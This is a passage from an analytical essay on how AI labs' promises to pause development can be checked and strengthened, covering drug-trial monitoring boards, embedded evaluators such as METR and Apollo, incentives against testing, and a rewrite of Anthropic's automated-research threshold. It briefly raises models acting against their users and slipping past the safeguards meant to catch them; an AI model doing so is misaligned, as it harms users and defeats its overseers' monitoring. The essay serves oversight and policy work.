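The first half of the hypothesis, that labs do what they can afford, is doubtful. All twenty companies at Seoul could afford to publish a framework, and eight didn't. If Google's framework required new tests for Deep Think, Google could also have afforded to publish them. A low cost seems to make compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

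Labs may also drop a rule because they think it does little good, rather than because it costs too much. Karnofsky gave both reasons when he defended the removal of Anthropic's pause, arguing that pausing alone would have been expensive and would have done little good. Either reason could lead a lab to drop a rule that is costly and ineffective, but a lab that cared only about cost would keep an ineffective rule that cost little. OpenAI might have dropped such a rule when it removed manipulation of the public from its voluntary framework, but outsiders don't know what keeping it would have cost.

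To test the hypothesis fairly, someone has to estimate the burden of a response before the lab decides whether to carry it out. Otherwise, one can call the burden small whenever a lab keeps its promise and too large whenever it doesn't. A reasonable measure would be weeks of delay as a share of the lab's lead over its closest rival. The hypothesis would be wrong if labs declared that they had reached thresholds whose safeguards weren't ready, stayed stopped for longer than their lead, and didn't change the rule. One such case would count heavily against the hypothesis, and two or three at different labs would probably be enough to abandon it.

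OpenAI's rewritten framework will provide an earlier test of the hypothesis. After Astra, OpenAI has a much better idea of how much it loses by halting at Critical. The hypothesis will look weaker if OpenAI keeps the halt and makes it harder to end, and stronger if it replaces the halt with a promise to apply safeguards it already has.

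## How to check and strengthen a stop condition

A regulator or board member can judge a promise to stop before anyone has to keep it. Each of the six steps from evidence to stop can fail differently, so the check below includes one question about each. If the written rule leaves a question open, the firm will answer it later, when it knows the consequences of each answer.

### Six questions to ask

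If the people who assess a stop condition are the only ones with the evidence, a missed trigger will probably stay hidden, so the first thing to check is who else has it. California gained a second source of evidence on self-driving cars when it let police issue notices of traffic violations. At an AI lab, the second source could be outside testers or the lab's own employees. Testers need access to secret systems, and each additional person with access could leak something. Employees already have access, but their reports may never leave the company. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a way to ask informally about possible violations of its safety policy. A second source is failing if it never disagrees with the firm, or if most of its information comes from the firm.

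The next thing to check is who classifies the evidence. The firm can use its own judgment, follow a definition written in advance, or let an outsider reclassify some of its cases. A written definition takes little effort but may not cover a new kind of danger. Reclassification takes expert time, though a random sample of the cases that the firm dismissed may be enough. At GM, such a sample would probably have included stalling Cobalts. It is a bad sign if many cases fall just short of the definition, or if the firm announces an exemption after seeing a result, as xAI did with its coding model.

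The rule should also cover uncertain results. A firm can carry on until someone proves the danger, or act as if the threshold has been reached until someone rules the danger out. Suppose an unnecessary stop would cost $500 million and wrongly carrying on would do $5 billion of harm. Stopping is then better whenever the chance of danger is above 500 / 5,500, or about 9 percent. Waiting for 90 percent certainty would make sense only if an unnecessary stop did nine times as much damage as wrongly carrying on. A cautious rule does produce more false alarms. If a firm orders more tests after bad results but not after good ones, it is probably not applying the rule as written.

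If a deadline runs from when the firm decides there is a problem, the firm can put off deciding, as car recalls show. Running it from when the evidence arrives is safer, but the firm may then have to report before it has checked anything. Two deadlines solve most of this problem, a short one for telling an outsider about the result and a longer one for deciding what it means. An auditor should worry if the firm always meets its deadlines but the evidence behind its decisions is months or years old.

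The fifth question is which activities stop. A complete halt is easy to verify, but it can block the work needed to understand the danger. A partial halt is less disruptive, but the firm has to list the affected activities before the trigger occurs. OpenAI already knew what Astra could do when it decided which work on the model to pause. If a firm declares that a trigger has been met and no launch, sale or training run changes, the condition may not have stopped anything.

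The last thing to check is who can restart the activity or change the rule. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. It said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. That explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but the same company missed the deadline and then extended it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company can change the policy at any time, so relying on the policy means trusting the company. One protection is to apply a change only to models whose training starts after it, although this also keeps a bad rule in force longer. The clearest warning sign is a pattern of changes made shortly before the stop condition is likely to be triggered.

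A single weak step can make a stop condition unreliable even when the other steps work well. If five steps each work 95 percent of the time and a sixth works half the time, a trigger leads to a proper stop about 39 percent of the time, assuming the failures are unrelated. Raising the weak step to 90 percent would increase this to about 70 percent, while making the other five perfect would increase it only to 50 percent.

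### Boards that monitor drug trials

Many large drug trials have an independent monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the sponsor. During the trial, the board can see how patients on the drug are doing compared with the other patients, while the sponsor's staff usually can't. The board meets on a schedule, compares the results with limits set before the trial, and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

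A limit on deaths can be quite simple. If a drug has no effect on deaths and the two groups are the same size, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. With D deaths in total, the gap between the groups then has a standard deviation of about √D. The board divides the gap by that figure:

z = (deaths on the drug − deaths on placebo) / √D

If the board looked only once, it might stop at a z beyond 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone produces 5 percent of the time. But a board that looks five times and uses 1.96 each time has about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. One common rule, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, therefore requires a z of 3 to stop at any look before the last. Chance produces a gap that large only about 0.3 percent of the time at any one look.

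Merck's Alzheimer's trials of Vioxx had no such board, but the boundary can be applied to their figures. In Merck's internal analysis of April 2001, 34 patients had died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo, so z was 22 / √46, or 3.24. The July report to the FDA listed 29 and 17 deaths, which give 12 / √46, or 1.77. The total was 46 both times, so whether the result crossed the boundary depended on how Merck counted the deaths. A numerical limit therefore needs a fixed counting rule. The plan for these trials already had one, which matched the April count.

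The April figure combines two trials, one of which had finished. A board watching only the trial still running would have seen 21 deaths against 9, for a z of 2.19. That is below 3, but boards often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, since patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The result would have crossed a harm limit of 2. An independent board might still have let the trial continue, but its members would have had no stake in the drug.

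A monitoring board can't order a sponsor to do anything. The sponsor usually pays the board's members and makes the final decision, though the FDA can halt a trial. The board has influence because a sponsor that ignored it would find that hard to justify to the FDA, the trial's doctors or a court. A board can also complain to people other than the sponsor. In March 2021, the board for AstraZeneca's American COVID-19 vaccine trial told US health officials that the company's announcement might have relied on outdated data. The officials made the complaint public, and within days the company lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79 to 76 percent.

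Sponsors have followed boards' advice at great cost. Merck ended a trial of Vioxx on a board's recommendation and withdrew the drug within about a week. In December 2006, the board for a trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer's new cholesterol drug, recommended stopping after 82 patients had died on the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the drug's development that weekend, after spending roughly $800 million on it. But these two cases don't show how often sponsors comply, because boards' recommendations are usually confidential, and one that a sponsor rejected would be much less likely to become public than one that ended a trial.

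AI labs could copy the board's independence and its access to results more easily than its stopping boundary. A trial counts deaths in two comparable groups, and nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model is dangerous. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute.

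### Outside evaluators at AI labs

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

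Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. In November, METR published its first major report from inside the company, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that report, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could at least disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

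A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions, and on December 4 Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White (2026) acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

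*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about the authority, so METR can provide evidence but cannot make binding decisions. METR does criticize Anthropic, however. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

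OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will study how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company monitors them (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these terms fall short of that offer.

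Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that criticism, since it says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

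These limits may already matter. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, so Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against their users or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did.

None of the published terms lets an assessor order OpenAI to stop. But Transluce's full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that under OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, directors deciding on safety may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits. This arrangement is the closest any lab has come to a monitoring board with the power to stop a release, though the committee belongs to OpenAI's parent foundation.

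In a third arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 as part of the White House accord, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to audit against.

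| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may redact | Can an outsider order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring board in a drug trial | Usually the sponsor | The board's reports are normally confidential | The board can't, but the FDA can |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment, office space and free use of its models | Anthropic, though METR can disclose that it did | No |
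| Four assessors at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI, on request | No, though a committee of the foundation's board can halt a release |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Presumably the companies that hire them | Not yet clear | No; the accord is voluntary |

The donor-funded model keeps auditors from depending on the firms they audit, but it probably can't cover every lab. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would fund them.

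### The objection that penalties discourage looking

If stopping is very expensive, a firm may prefer not to find out whether it has to. Suppose a lab would stop if a test showed that its model had crossed a threshold. The test costs $10 million, stopping costs $500 million, and the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 30 percent. The expected cost of testing is 10 + 0.3 × 500, or $160 million. If the lab doesn't test and the model has crossed the threshold, there is a 30 percent chance that somebody finds out, which would cost the lab $1.2 billion. The expected cost of not testing is 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,200, or $108 million, so the lab has a financial reason not to test.

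The objection is right about the cost of stopping. If stopping cost only $300 million, the expected cost of testing would fall to $100 million, and the lab would test. But a harsher penalty for carrying on can also lead the lab to test. If the penalty were $2 billion instead of $1.2 billion, the expected cost of not testing would be $180 million, and the lab would again choose to test. This works only if the penalty also applies to a lab that didn't know it should have stopped. If the law punishes only labs that knew, a lab that doesn't test pays no penalty, and a larger fine gives it another reason to avoid the test.

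Regulators can also require the test. A guaranteed fine of $60 million for skipping it would raise the expected cost of not testing to $168 million, just enough to change the lab's choice. But a lab can meet this requirement with a poor test. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason before answering. It disclosed this and thought the resulting risk was low. If regulators require a test, someone must therefore be able to judge its quality, and embedded evaluators are well placed to do so.

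Regulators can make it easier to admit a problem by treating early disclosure leniently. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations and report them within 21 days, and competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess. A smaller fine would help less with an AI lab, because declaring a trigger hurts the lab mainly by putting it behind its rivals. A faster review of the lab's safeguards, or a prompt test of its rivals' models for the same capability, would be a more useful reward. Either would require a regulator with more authority than any US regulator now has.

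Penalties can also lead labs to set higher or vaguer thresholds, especially when the law enforces whatever a lab has promised. Testing duties and leniency don't solve that. An outside body has to set a minimum threshold, or at least approve the lab's. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organizations they license, according to ABC News. A government threshold might be out of date within months, so it would be safer to let labs propose revisions and have an outside body accept or reject them.

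### One clause, rewritten

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good clause to test because the company may be close to it. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), "We will consider this threshold to be met if we determine that either" Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers or automation has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI. The policy now in force keeps both conditions.

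The second condition shows how much discretion the words "we determine" allow. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

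METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

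Whether this meets the threshold depends on the baseline. Compared with the earlier period, Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. But if AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be multiplying current progress by only about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 3 rather than 2. With the same 80 percent share, progress without AI would be 1.4 times the old rate and the multiplier would be about 2.1 (3 / 1.4), which is over the threshold. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic has crossed it, and neither the evidence nor the clause could disprove either answer from Anthropic.

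The clause does badly on the other questions too. It sets no date by which Anthropic must decide and doesn't explain what to do with an estimate whose range includes 2. What follows from crossing the threshold depends on other parts of the policy, including the conditions about rivals. A version that an outsider could check might read:

> Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an outside evaluator that Anthropic does not pay will publish an estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval, of how fast Anthropic's models improved over the past 12 months. The estimate will be expressed as a multiple of their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the evaluator will use a method it published before the quarter began. The threshold is met if the top of the interval is 2 or higher, or if no estimate appears on time. From the fifth working day after the threshold is met, Anthropic will start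 no new pretraining run until the evaluator confirms that every safeguard listed in this policy is in place. The evaluator will publish the start date of each pretraining run. Anthropic may not redact these dates, the estimate, the interval or the confirmation. Any change to this clause takes effect six months after Anthropic announces it.

On METR's benchmark figures, this threshold would already be met, because the interval reaches 2.8. A threshold that used only the central estimate of 1.9 would not be met. The cautious version could halt new training when progress had actually sped up by only 50%, so Anthropic might reasonably prefer the central estimate. With either version, everyone would know whether the threshold had been met as soon as the estimate was published.

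The rewrite also drops the question of what caused the acceleration, because METR considers its own estimate of AI's share very uncertain. A large purchase of computing power could therefore trigger a stop. The evaluator has to choose a method in advance because METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Covering the replacement of all of Anthropic's researchers would need a separate clause with its own test.

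Anthropic would probably object that it can't accept such a rule while its rivals don't. It could keep an exception based on what rivals do and let the evaluator decide whether it applies, although the evaluator would then need evidence from other labs. Because Anthropic could still end the evaluator's access, a missing estimate should count as a met threshold. Anthropic would then have to stop starting new training runs if it ended that access.
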